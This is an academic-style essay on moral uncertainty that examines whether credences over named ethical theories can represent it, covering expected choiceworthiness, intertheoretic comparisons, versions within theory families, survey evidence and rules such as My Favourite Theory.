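# Can credences over a few named ethical theories represent moral uncertainty?

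## The standard model of moral uncertainty

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what is right or valuable that would remain even if a person knew all the ordinary facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) introduces it with the example of Alice, who has £20 to spend. She could eat out at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. If Alice wonders whether the nets work, her uncertainty is descriptive, and better information about nets would settle it. But even if she knew everything about what the money would do, she might still not know whether she has to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

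Philosophers, and more recently AI researchers, usually represent moral uncertainty as a set of credences in moral theories. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, which the model treats as a probability. Someone might have a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Whether these two numbers can represent what that person is unsure about depends on what the list of theories may include and what the list is for.

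People debated how to act under moral uncertainty long before the standard model existed. In the seventeenth century, Catholic theologians argued over whether one may do something that is only probably permissible, with the Jansenists taking a more cautious view than the lenient Jesuits. The modern debate grew rapidly after Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*.

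Utilitarianism and deontology appear on the list most often, and virtue ethics considerably less often. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one whose consequences maximise well-being, counting everyone impartially. Deontologists hold that people have duties and prohibitions to follow, and that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. Virtue ethicists put moral character first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) contrasts the three using the example of someone who obviously needs help: a utilitarian would help because of the well-being that results, a deontologist because a moral rule such as the Golden Rule calls for it, and a virtue ethicist because helping is what a charitable person does. Here they agree on the act but differ over the reason for it. Each name covers a theory family, a group of theories that can disagree with one another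 about other cases.

### The formal model

Szabo and Modgil (2026), building on MacAskill and colleagues, state the model in *Accounting for Context*. The model starts with a set *A* of options and a set *T* of moral theories. Formally, a moral theory is a function that gives every option a number, called its choiceworthiness, which measures how strong the reasons for choosing it are according to that theory. A credence function *c* gives each theory in *T* a number strictly between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to 1. The model represents a person's moral uncertainty entirely by the pair ⟨*T*, *c*⟩, so a theory missing from *T* has no influence on any later step.

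Szabo and Modgil use the pair to align a machine with a population. They read each credence as the share of people who favour that theory, so a public split evenly between deontological and consequentialist evaluation gets 0.5 and 0.5. But the model was first meant to capture one person's doubt, which is different from a group's disagreement even when both produce the same numbers.

The most popular rule for acting on such a pair, as Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) report in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. This is the average of an option's choiceworthiness across the theories, with each theory's credence as its weight:

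EC(*a*) = Σ *c*(*t*) × *t*(*a*), summing over every theory *t* in *T*.

The formula has the same structure as expected utility in ordinary decision theory, with moral theories in place of states of the world. Its defenders see this similarity as an advantage. They argue that people use the same decision theory for uncertainty about the weather and about elections, so they would need a special reason to use a different one for morality.

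Jennifer Rose Carr's case Go Vegan, from *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), is a simple example of the arithmetic. A person is choosing between eating meat and going vegan and unsure whether animals have moral standing.

| | Animals have moral standing | Animals have no moral standing |
|---|---|---|
| Eat meat | −1000 | 3 |
| Go vegan | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the person's credence in standing is only 1%. Eating meat then has an expected choiceworthiness of (0.01 × −1000) + (0.99 × 3) = −10 + 2.97 = −7.03. Going vegan scores 0, so it ranks higher, even though the person is 99% sure there is nothing wrong with eating meat. The two options tie at a credence of 3/1003, or about 0.3%.

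Many people find this sensitivity to stakes attractive. Drivers, for example, wear seatbelts without expecting to crash. But Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, points out a drawback he calls swamping. A theory that someone thinks is almost certainly false can determine what they do if the differences in its scores are large enough.

The formula can also favour an option that no theory ranks first. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd gives a case with two theories, at credences of 0.51 and 0.49. Option A scores 10 on the likelier theory and −10 on the other, option B scores 9 on both, and option C scores −10 on the likelier theory and 10 on the other. The expected scores are 0.2 for A, 9 for B and −0.2 for C. My Favourite Theory, the rule that one should act on the theory one has most credence in, selects A despite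 a 49% chance of doing something terrible, whereas most people would prefer B.

### What may go on the list

The hypotheses in the Go Vegan table are two answers to one question, rather than theories such as utilitarianism and deontology, and the model works perfectly well with them. MacAskill and colleagues usually write as if the members of *T* were complete theories, such as a particular form of utilitarianism, but they add that the members could equally be "partially specified theories" or single considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. (A consideration is any feature that may count for or against an act.) Carr goes further and proposes a version of the model without theories.

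Lloyd defines a moral theory far more strictly, as "a maximally consistent conjunction of propositions about moral facts". For any moral claim, such a theory includes either the claim or its denial, and it never contradicts itself. He assumes, for simplicity, that the people who hold credences over these theories are idealised Bayesian reasoners, whose degrees of belief all follow the laws of probability. Even under this definition, the famous named theories are not the natural units to hold credences over. Lloyd's main example is an investment banker torn between two theories that agree about where she should work, what she should eat and what kind of friend she should be. They differ only over whether her donations should go first to global health or to future generations.

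So assigning credences to a few famous theories is only one use of the model. It is common partly because it matches one real kind of doubt. The essay *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* describes first-year students who finish an introductory ethics course deeply unsure which of the standard theories is correct. It also mentions people who waver on a single question, such as whether future people matter as much as present ones. Someone can be unsure about a question like that without ever having asked which theory is true.

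The mathematics requires that the units, whatever they are, exclude one another, together cover every possibility, and each settle how good the options are. The first two requirements mean that the units form a partition, a set of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. Without a partition, the credences are not probabilities of rival hypotheses, and an average weighted by them has no clear meaning.

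Exclusion is easy to violate by accident. A person who puts 0.6 on utilitarianism and 0.4 on consequentialism has made a mistake, because utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism and both could be true. The same mistake can occur with single considerations. For example, "animals have moral standing" and "killing is equivalent to letting die" are compatible. Each forms a partition with its own denial, but anyone unsure about both needs to list all four combinations of the claims and their denials.

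The failure of coverage is harder to notice. Credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology sum to 1, so taken literally, they mean that the person is certain one of the two theories is correct. Most people who offer such numbers would not want to claim that much. Adding a catch-all hypothesis, that the true theory is none of those listed, would make the list complete, but it is hard to see what score Alice's dinner could get under that hypothesis.

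Lloyd's maximal theories meet these two demands by definition, because any two of them disagree somewhere and together they cover every consistent moral view. But nobody could write one down. People can state the looser units of MacAskill and colleagues, but then somebody has to check case by case whether those units exclude one another and cover every view.

The hardest requirement to meet is that each theory determine how good the options are, because the formula needs an interval scale and not just verdicts of right or wrong. On such a scale, the gap between two options can be, for instance, twice the gap between two others. Makins notes that the Ten Commandments do not give remembering the Sabbath a value of 10 and coveting a neighbour's wife a value of −50, or even rank the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about Kantianism, which sorts acts by whether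 they satisfy the Categorical Imperative and provides no ratio of wrongness between murder and lying.

MacAskill and colleagues accept that some theories only rank options, and for those theories they replace the average with a method modelled on voting. Carr doubts that many such theories are credible. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of a choice between giving $5,000 to a malaria charity, giving $4,999 to it, and bombing a school. If a theory only ranks these options, the bombing comes last but is in no sense much worse than giving $4,999. Carr calls that absurd, and suggests that plausible theories have some rough sense of magnitude even where they lack exact numbers. That seems right, but the formula requires more than rough magnitudes. Go Vegan has a milder form of the same gap, because the claim that animals have moral standing does not yield −1000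 unless someone decides how much standing they have.

Côté (2023) gives the most radical version of this worry in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*. He argues from impossibility results that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on reasonable and very minimal definitions of a moral theory. If he is right, the problem lies in the notion of a moral theory itself, regardless of which theories are named.

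### Scores without a common scale

Even when every theory on the list assigns numbers, the numbers may not belong on one scale. An interval scale has no natural unit or zero point, so multiplying all of a theory's scores by the same positive number changes the credence-weighted average without changing the theory itself. Makins imagines a lottery winner with 0.4 credence in an impartial view, on which giving the money to the Malaria Consortium scores 1000 and giving it to family scores 10, and 0.6 credence in a family-centred view, on which the scores are 40 and 60. The expected score is 424 for the charity and 40 for family. If the impartial view's scores are divided by 100, which changes nothing in that view, the expected scores become 28 and 36.04, and the recommendation is to give the money to family instead.

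Another difficulty arises when theories disagree about what makes things valuable. If happiness is the only source of value in one theory and virtue the only source in another, neither theory contains an exchange rate between happiness and virtue. Carr compares averaging the two theories' scores to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. In the encyclopedia's example, a person who could kill one person to save five divides their credence evenly between classical utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing the innocent. The formula gives no answer until someone decides whether four additional deaths on the utilitarian scale outweigh one violation on the deontological scale.

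Philosophers have proposed several solutions to the comparison problem. Variance voting rescales each theory's scores to equal variance before weighting them by credence. Another approach builds a common measure from something both theories value. If two views both assign value to well-being and differ only over whether beauty has value too, a unit of well-being can serve as that measure. This helps most when the rival hypotheses are similar. Go Vegan can be read that way, since both columns can put the same value on a good meal and differ only about the animal. Utilitarianism and Kantianism have no obvious shared value to use, so the comparison problem is worst when the hypotheses are a list of famous theories.

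### What the model could be adequate for

The question of whether a short list of ethical theories is adequate can be read in at least three ways, and answering one does not answer the others.

Asking whether credences can represent moral uncertainty may mean asking whether they match the doubter's actual state of mind. Defenders of the model claim little about this. MacAskill and colleagues say that they use a single number for each theory for convenience, that imprecise credences would serve them as well, and that they take no position on whether the numbers stand for the credences a person has or ought to have.

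The question may instead be about guidance, meaning whether acting on the list leads to sensible choices. The list can do this even if it describes a person's uncertainty poorly. In Go Vegan, any credence in animal standing above 0.3% gives the same recommendation, so a person who can say only "somewhere between 1% and 30%" doesn't need a more precise estimate.

Some philosophers reject guidance as a goal because they deny that moral uncertainty affects what one ought to do. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) describes Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, having already taught her twin brother. After hearing some conservative speeches, Bob has a 10% credence that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the wrong is grave enough, breaking the promise has the higher expected choiceworthiness. Harman thinks that Bob should simply teach her, and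 that Sue could fairly resent him if he refused. She argues more generally that if moral credences determined what people ought to do, anyone certain of a false morality would be blameless for acting on it. She rejects that conclusion, but grants that rejecting it is controversial.

Weatherson (2014) reaches a similar conclusion in *Running Risks Morally*. In his example, Martha has studied the arguments and is nearly sure that eating steak is permissible, and she is right. He argues that her remaining doubt gives her no reason to order the tofu, and that ordering it only as a hedge would show an unattractive concern with being in the right rather than a concern for cows. Weatherson admits that this view is not intuitive. The usual reply is that people have no direct access to the true moral principles and must decide using only their uncertain beliefs. That reply has force, but Bob's case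 remains uncomfortable. If Harman and Weatherson are right, no list of moral credences, short or long, determines how anyone should act, though it could still describe a person's doubts.

The remaining reading concerns learning. People change their moral views when they meet good arguments, and MacAskill and colleagues devote a chapter to the value of moral information, which they say bears on how worthwhile it is to study ethics. A list that allows for learning must contain credences that an argument can change. Suppose Alice has 0.6 credence in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, and a friend persuades her that distance makes no difference to what people owe one another. Utilitarians already think this, but deontologists disagree among themselves. The 0.4 doesn't show how Alice divided her credence between the two kinds of deontology, so the model can't show how far it should move. If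 her list had contained "distance matters" and "distance does not matter", she would have known which credence to raise.

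## What the name of a theory leaves undecided

Alice's credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology don't show how she divides each among versions of the theory. This matters even if she never hears a new argument, because the formula requires a score for every option, and the name of a family of theories doesn't provide one.

### Choices inside the two families

The best-known form of utilitarianism is Jeremy Bentham's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes it as the view that people must always produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain for everyone concerned, and that the value of a pleasure depends only on its intensity and duration. Few philosophers accept this theory unaltered, but someone can change it in many ways and still be a utilitarian.

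Utilitarians disagree about what welfare is. John Stuart Mill thought that intellectual pleasures were better in kind than bodily ones, so that no amount of bodily pleasure could match enough intellectual pleasure. Others think that welfare is getting what one wants, or having certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, whether or not one enjoys them. Rule utilitarians judge an act by whether it fits the code that would produce the most welfare if the vast majority of people accepted it, rather than by how much welfare the act itself produces. Utilitarians must also choose between maximising total welfare and maximising average welfare, and decide whose welfare counts and how much, for instance whether a hen's pain matters as much as a similar pain in a human.

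A standard objection to Bentham separates several of these versions. Suppose that surgeons could lobotomise people so that they enjoyed simple bodily pleasures free of intellectual discontent, and that this would produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Bentham's theory requires the operations. Mill could reject them because they destroy the capacity for higher pleasures. If welfare is getting what one wants, people's strong wish to keep their minds intact counts against the operations. A rule utilitarian would have to ask what would happen if nearly everyone accepted a rule allowing them. The total and average views agree here because the operations do not change the number of people.

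Deontologists disagree about which duties people have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) recounts two cases by Judith Jarvis Thomson. David, a transplant surgeon, could save five patients by killing a healthy man and using his organs. Edward, the driver of a runaway trolley, could save five people on the track by turning onto a side track where one person would die. Most people think David must not kill the man and Edward may turn the trolley. But a deontologist whose rule is never to kill an innocent person must forbid both acts. One whose rule is never to use a person as a means can allow Edward to turn, since turning would save the five even if the side track were empty.

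Deontologists also differ over whether a prohibition has exceptions. If David could save a million people instead of five, an absolutist would still forbid the killing, while someone who thinks large enough stakes override the prohibition might permit it.

Deontologists also disagree about risk. Someone who forbids every act that might kill an innocent person has to forbid driving. Suppose she instead forbids only acts with more than a 5% chance of killing someone. An act with a 4% chance is then permissible, but ten such acts, if their risks are independent, have about a one in three chance of killing at least one person. She has to decide whether to judge the ten acts one by one or together, and being a deontologist does not settle that.

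### Which way does utilitarianism count?

Suppose someone is choosing between two plans for a small settlement. The plans differ only in how many people will live there and how well. Under plan A, 22 people will each have a welfare of 5. Under plan B, 10 people will each have a welfare of 10.

| | Plan A | Plan B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 110 | 100 | +10 |
| Average welfare | 5 | 10 | −5 |

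Total utilitarianism favours A by 10 units and average utilitarianism favours B by 5. Let *q* be the share of the planner's credence in utilitarianism that goes to the total view, with the rest going to the average view. Taken as a family, utilitarianism then favours A by

10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 15*q* − 5.

This is negative when *q* is below 1/3 and positive above it. So a planner who reports only a credence in "utilitarianism" has not said whether that credence supports A or B, or how strongly.

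The gap can change the final decision. Suppose the planner has 0.6 credence in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a deontological theory on which B is better by 5 units. A's overall lead is then 0.6(15*q* − 5) − (0.4 × 5), or 9*q* − 5. If all the utilitarian credence goes to the total view, A wins by 4, and if it all goes to the average view, B wins by 5. The result changes at *q* = 5/9, even though the credences in utilitarianism and the deontological theory stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

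The calculation also assumes that one unit of total welfare is worth one unit of average welfare. If the planner instead multiplied the average view's scores by 10, so that both views gave plan B a score of 100, B's lead on the average view would be 50 and the family would favour A only if *q* was above 5/6. So the problem of comparing theories can arise between two forms of utilitarianism that agree on what welfare is.

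For many choices, none of this matters. For example, when the number of people is fixed, total and average welfare rise and fall together, so the two views favour the same option whatever the value of *q*. The family name is enough to identify the favoured option whenever all the versions a person takes seriously agree on it.

### Names that overlap

A theory can also agree with one from another family about a case where it disagrees with one from its own. Brad Hooker's rule consequentialism allows that things other than pleasure and pain matter, and its verdicts are very close to those of common-sense morality. Most deontologists would say that David must not kill his healthy patient, and a rule consequentialist of this kind would probably agree, reasoning that a code permitting such killings would do great harm. Bentham's theory is also called consequentialist, but it requires David to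 kill if that really would produce the most pleasure.

Derek Parfit argued for a much wider agreement. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the central argument of his *On What Matters* is that the best versions of Kantianism, rule consequentialism and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism all agree about which acts are wrong. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit combined the three into the Triple Theory, which Times Higher Education reports as holding that an act is wrong just when it is disallowed by principles that are "optimific, uniquely universally willable, and not reasonably rejectable". Roughly, optimific principles are those that would make things go best, and uniquely universally willable principles are the only ones that everyone could will as universal laws.

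Parfit's original title was *Climbing the Mountain*. McNaughton and Rawling explain in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles* that he saw the three theories as compatible, like climbers taking different routes to one summit. If they are compatible, all three could be true, so a list that gives each a separate credence is not a partition. Treating them as rival accounts of why acts are wrong could restore the partition, but then some of the uncertainty on the list would not be about which acts are wrong. That uncertainty could still affect the formula, since theories that condemn the same acts may differ on how bad each one is.

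The convergence is controversial. *Climb every mountain?* (2009) contends that Parfit's argument is unsound, partly because he misunderstood how a plausible rule consequentialism should allow for differences in how many people might accept the ideal code. So whether rule consequentialism converges with Kantianism depends partly on the version of rule consequentialism. Even if Parfit is right, his Triple Theory does not include act consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. Most people mean a form of that view when they include utilitarianism in a list of theories.

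Some philosophers try to bring deontology under act consequentialism as well, by "consequentializing" it. The method in *Consequentializing moral theories* is to rank outcomes by whatever features a theory treats as relevant to whether acts are right. An outcome here is everything that would be true if someone performed the act, including that they broke a promise. If outcomes with broken promises rank lower, an act consequentialist can condemn promise-breaking even when it doesn't reduce happiness.

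That ranking alone does not reproduce deontology. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. One broken promise is better than two, but according to common sense, Abe should still keep his. The usual solution is to give each person their own ranking. Abe ranks the outcome in which he keeps his promise above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs, because he has a special responsibility for his own promises. More generally, one can rank the outcome of every act a deontologist permits above the outcomes of the alternatives the deontologist forbids. The new theory then permits and forbids the same acts as the deontologist's.

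James Dreier thinks that a theory and its consequentialized counterpart differ only in notation, like the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A consequentialist theory can also be rewritten in nonconsequentialist terms. A Kantian who assumed that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure would agree with Bentham about which acts are right.

Campbell Brown denies that the method always works. Some deontologists believe in dilemmas in which every available act is wrong, whereas an ordinary ranking has at least one outcome with nothing above it. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that the method fails even for Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics. But the method can be a problem for a list of theories without working for every theory. If it works for one deontological theory that a person takes seriously, the same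 verdicts can appear under "deontology" or "consequentialism", depending on how that person explains them. In a Daily Nous guest post, *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Douglas Portmore rejects the textbook habit of defining the two by contrast with each other.

Consequentializing can also help produce the scores the formula needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Seth Lazar consequentializes his own deontological theory for this purely practical reason. He ranks outcomes to match the theory's verdicts when all the facts are known, then uses decision theory to work out its verdicts under risk. Another deontologist could rank the outcomes differently and reach other verdicts about risk, so Lazar's scores apply to his own theory, not to deontology in general.

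### What philosophers report

The largest body of evidence on how philosophers use these names comes from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, an online survey of academic philosophers. The organisers invited 7,685 people, mostly faculty members in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 completed it, or 23%. One question read "Normative ethics: deontology, consequentialism, or virtue ethics?" Respondents could accept a view or lean towards it, and they could endorse more than one. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these figures for the 1,741 who answered:

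| | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards this view only |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 32.05% | 19.70% |
| Consequentialism | 30.56% | 21.42% |
| Virtue ethics | 36.99% | 25.04% |

The remaining 33.83% did not choose exactly one of the three. About 15% of respondents endorsed a combination, and about 18% gave some other answer. The most common write-in answers were pluralism (31 respondents) and particularism (23). Particularists doubt that general principles determine what is right. Respondents could also answer that the question was too unclear, that there was no fact of the matter or that they were undecided. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* lists these options for another question in the survey. In *Editors' thoughts*, the survey's editors, Bourget and Chalmers, agree with critics that the answers on offer were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive. They add that some respondents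 may have overlooked the options for combined and alternative views.

These percentages show how many philosophers favour each view, not how much credence each philosopher has in it. Someone who leans towards deontology might have a credence in it of 0.4 or 0.8. Endorsing two views is also different from dividing one's credence between them. A person with 0.5 in deontology and 0.5 in virtue ethics thinks that exactly one of them is true and does not know which, while a person who accepts both may have no doubt and think that each is right about part of morality.

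PhilPapers also uses a scoring rule to convert answers into weights. These look more like credences but aren't, because one person's weights need not add up to 100. A view gets 100 from someone who accepts it, 75 from someone who leans towards it, 50 from someone neutral, 25 from someone who leans towards another view and 0 from someone who rejects it. A philosopher who leans towards deontology therefore contributes 75 to deontology and 25 to each of the other two views, for a total of 125.

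The survey gives some evidence of how much the names leave open. When asked whether one should push a man off a footbridge to save five people on the track below, 22% of respondents favoured pushing and 56% were against. The correlation between favouring consequentialism and favouring pushing was 0.42, so each answer statistically accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. Uncertain or careless answers may partly explain why the correlation wasn't higher, but consequentialists who care about rules or rights also have principled reasons not to push. Philosophers also disagree about welfare. Of the 967 who answered that question, 53% favoured a list of objective goods, 19% the satisfaction of desires, and 13% pleasure or other experiences, the kind of view Bentham held.

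### Doubt about how to apply a theory

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, reply to the complaint that a person can accept a theory and still not know how to apply it. They treat such doubt as doubt between fully specified versions of the theory. The settlement planner, for example, would replace the entry "utilitarianism, 0.6" with 0.6*q* for total utilitarianism and 0.6(1 − *q*) for average utilitarianism. This is correct as a point about the formal model, because anything that leaves a score open is not a single theory in the model's sense.

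But probably no one could list all the versions. There are already 24 combinations if we consider only two ways of adding up welfare, three accounts of what welfare is, the choice between acts and rules, and the choice between counting only humans and counting all sentient animals. Each further yes-or-no question doubles the number, so ten more would bring it to 24,576.

Some questions also have infinitely many answers. Schefflerian utilitarianism, named after the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, lets people give their own welfare ten times the weight of anyone else's. Suppose a woman can relieve either her own pain or equally bad pain in each of several strangers. With a weight of ten, she may help herself if there are up to ten strangers, but must help them if there are eleven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the choice of ten seems arbitrary, and any other number above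 1 would give another version. She could still spread her credence over a range of weights. If she thought every weight between 1 and 21 equally likely, her credence that she must help eleven strangers would be 0.5. So infinitely many versions are manageable if they differ in one known respect.

Some doubts about how to apply a theory are factual rather than moral. A rule utilitarian may not know which code would do the most good if nearly everyone accepted it. That depends on how people would behave, so it counts as ordinary factual uncertainty in the model.

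A harder case is someone who doesn't know what her own principle implies. A Kantian might be certain that people must show proper respect for humanity, but unsure whether this forbids lying to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding. Gustafsson and Torpman would divide her credence between a Kantianism that permits the lie and one that forbids it. But if proper respect forbids the lie, the permissive version is a misreading of the principle, and she has given credence to something that could not be true. Lloyd's idealised reasoners never do this, but ordinary people often do. She may also have had no view about such lies until somebody described the murderer to her, in which case she could not have listed the two versions beforehand.

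Gustafsson and Torpman's method works best for a single decision in which the open questions are already known. The planner needed only *q*, and could ignore the other differences between versions of utilitarianism because the example fixed everyone's welfare and left out animals. People who give their credences as 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology have usually not worked out which questions are open, and the two numbers do not determine how they would divide their credence among versions of each theory if they did.

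## When two versions count as one theory

A planner might replace the entry "utilitarianism, 0.6" with separate, more precise entries for total and average utilitarianism. Under some rules for acting on moral credences, this can reverse a decision even when both versions imply the same choice. Anyone who uses one of these rules needs a principle of individuation, which settles whether two formulations count as one theory.

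### My Favourite Theory

The problem is most obvious for My Favourite Theory, the rule that one should act on the theory one finds most credible. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) says the rule captures how many people handle moral uncertainty. They call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians, and try to do what their theory requires. The rule also avoids the comparison problem, because following it doesn't require comparing one theory's scores with another's.

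The simplest form of the rule goes wrong when two theories tie for first place. MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, whose credence is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either, he could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. The rule also gives no reason to avoid a moral risk, even when avoiding it has no downside. If someone's favourite theory permits two acts and their other theory forbids one of them, the rule treats the acts as equally appropriate. Gustafsson and Torpman repaired both faults in their 2014 defence of the rule. In their version, someone with tied theories may not switch to the one they have violated most recently, and someone whose favourite theory permits every option follows the next most credible theory.

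These repairs do not help with the case of Sophie, also from MacAskill and colleagues. Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 40% credence in a form of non-consequentialism that forbids the killing and 60% in a hedonistic utilitarianism that requires it, so My Favourite Theory requires her to kill. She then learns of a subtle distinction and realises that her utilitarianism is really two theories, and she has 30% credence in each. Both require the killing, but non-consequentialism, at 40%, is now her favourite theory, so My Favourite Theory requires her to refrain. Yet what she learned had no bearing on whether to kill the one person, and she is still 60% confident that killing is right.

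An obvious remedy is My Favourite Option, the rule of choosing the option most likely to be right. Under this rule, Sophie would kill whether or not she had learned of the distinction. But the rule can lead someone through a series of swaps back to the option she started with. Suppose she divides her credence equally among three theories, which rank three options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three theories rank C above A, two rank B above C, and two rank A above B. If she starts with A and always swaps for the option that is more likely to be better, she will move to C, then to B, then back to A. If she pays a small price for each swap, she ends up with the same option and less money. Philosophers call this a value pump, and Gustafsson and Torpman rejected My Favourite Option because of it.

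### Gustafsson and Torpman's principle

They kept My Favourite Theory instead and added a principle of individuation. Under this principle, two theories are versions of one theory if and only if you are certain that you will never face a situation in which they prescribe differently. If you are certain of this for T1 and T2, and also for T2 and T3, you must be certain of it for T1 and T3. The versions therefore fall into groups that do not overlap, which gives a definite count of theories.

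However, the count depends on a person's expectations about the future as well as on the theories. If Sophie is certain that her two forms of utilitarianism will never disagree about any choice she faces, they count as one theory with 60% of her credence, and she must kill. If she thinks there is even a one in a million chance that they will disagree about some choice decades from now, they count as two theories, and she must not kill. It is hard to believe that such a remote possibility about a different choice could settle whether she should kill someone today.

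The problem gets worse as the number of versions grows. Suppose someone has 2% credence in a utilitarian theory that requires a certain lie, and 98% in Kantianism, divided equally among 100 versions. All 100 forbid the lie, but any two of them might disagree about some other choice she could face. Under the principle, each version is a separate theory with a credence of 0.98%. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, so she must tell the lie even though she is 98% sure that it is wrong.

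MacAskill and colleagues make this objection using prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Their character Tracy can provide a larger total benefit distributed unequally or a slightly smaller one distributed equally. She has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ in how much extra weight they give the worse off. All 98 favour the equal distribution, but My Favourite Theory selects the unequal one. They argue that every real decision-maker, like Tracy, has a vanishingly small credence in any one theory. That seems right, because if someone divided a 60% credence in utilitarianism equally among the 24,576 versions that a dozen or so open questions can generate, each version would get about 0.002%.

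In unpublished work, Gustafsson replied that the objection relies on the principle that a conscientious person would never do what is almost certainly wrong when an alternative is almost certainly right. He argued that people who followed this principle would sometimes choose a sequence of acts that is worse than another available to them. MacAskill and colleagues answered that they do not assume the principle and could not, since it conflicts with maximising expected choiceworthiness. In Go Vegan, for example, eating meat is 99% likely to be the better option, yet going vegan has the higher expected choiceworthiness.

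Gustafsson later restated his reply as a dilemma. If the objection assumes that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, that assumption leads to the same cycles as My Favourite Option. The cycles arise even if she follows the majority only when it is overwhelming. With 100 theories and 100 options ranked in the same rotating pattern as before, each swap is to an option that 99 of the theories rank higher, yet the swaps lead back to the start. If the objection instead assumes that the 98 prioritarian theories belong together, then there is a favoured way to group theories after all, and My Favourite Theory can use it.

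He does not specify what that grouping would be, and a helpful one is hard to find. The 98 versions seem to belong together in Tracy's case because they agree about her choice. But grouping theories by their verdicts on the choice at hand, and then following the largest group, is the same as following My Favourite Option. Gustafsson also suggests that a theory with an arbitrary element, such as the exact extra weight for the worse off, may deserve its disadvantage. But Tracy could already have accounted for that arbitrariness when she assigned 98% to prioritarianism as a whole, and then the rule would penalise the view for it twice.

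Much therefore depends on whether cyclic preferences are irrational. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their own approach can produce them across different choices. They cite Arif Ahmed's argument that people with such preferences can avoid exploitation. Gustafsson thinks a very small amount of planning ahead is enough to refute Ahmed's argument.

Christian Tarsney suggested a coarser rule, which combines all the theories that share a scale and then follows the most credible group. This would help Tracy if the prioritarian theories shared a scale, but even closely related theories may not. Suppose a prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length in years, while a utilitarian uses the length itself. Nine more years are worth 9 units to the utilitarian, whoever gets them. To the prioritarian, they are worth 1 unit for someone who has lived 16 years, since the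 square root rises from 4 to 5, but only about 0.54 for someone who has lived 64. No single exchange rate between the two theories' units fits both cases. If none of Tracy's theories share a scale, Tarsney's rule leaves her with utilitarianism, as before.

Gustafsson has since rejected My Favourite Theory for a reason that has nothing to do with individuation, a problem he still considers not very worrying. In his example, a person has a credence of 1/2 in each of two theories. She knows that a newly published paper supports one of them, but not which. Suppose that reading it will raise her credence in the supported theory to 0.6, and that her next choice depends on what the paper says:

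| | Score on T1 | Score on T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Go up, if the paper supports T1 | 5 | 1 |
| Go up, if the paper supports T2 | 1 | 5 |
| Go down, in either case | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory she goes up whichever theory the paper supports. If T1 is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the paper supports it, so always going up has an expected score of (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4 on T1, and likewise on T2. Always going down scores 4 on both. Her plan is therefore worse than another available plan on every theory she takes seriously. Gustafsson gives a more complex example to show that the problem can arise even when the choices are the same whatever the news.

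The example involves only two theories, and they are clearly distinct, so no principle for individuating theories can fix the rule. The same example also counts against My Favourite Option, and against variance voting when it uses only the options available at the time. Expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem as long as a person keeps the same exchange rates between theories. Gustafsson thinks those rates are arbitrary, but concludes that maximising the expectation might still be the best approach.

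### Why identical copies do not change the expectation

Expected choiceworthiness also avoids Sophie's problem. Suppose a theory *t*, with credence *c*, turns out to have *n* versions, with credences *c*₁ to *c*ₙ that add up to *c*. Suppose also that every version gives each option the same score that *t* did. Before the split, *t* contributed *c* × *t*(*a*) to the expected choiceworthiness of an option *a*. Afterwards, the versions together contribute

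*c*₁*t*(*a*) + … + *c*ₙ*t*(*a*) = (*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ) × *t*(*a*) = *c* × *t*(*a*).

The other theories contribute what they did before, so the total is the same for every option.

In Sophie's case, suppose that killing the one person scores 9 more than refraining on utilitarianism, while refraining scores 20 more than killing on non-consequentialism. Killing has an overall lead of (0.6 × 9) − (0.4 × 20) = −2.6, so she should refrain. If utilitarianism splits into two identical versions at 0.3 each, the lead is 2.7 + 2.7 − 8, which is still −2.6.

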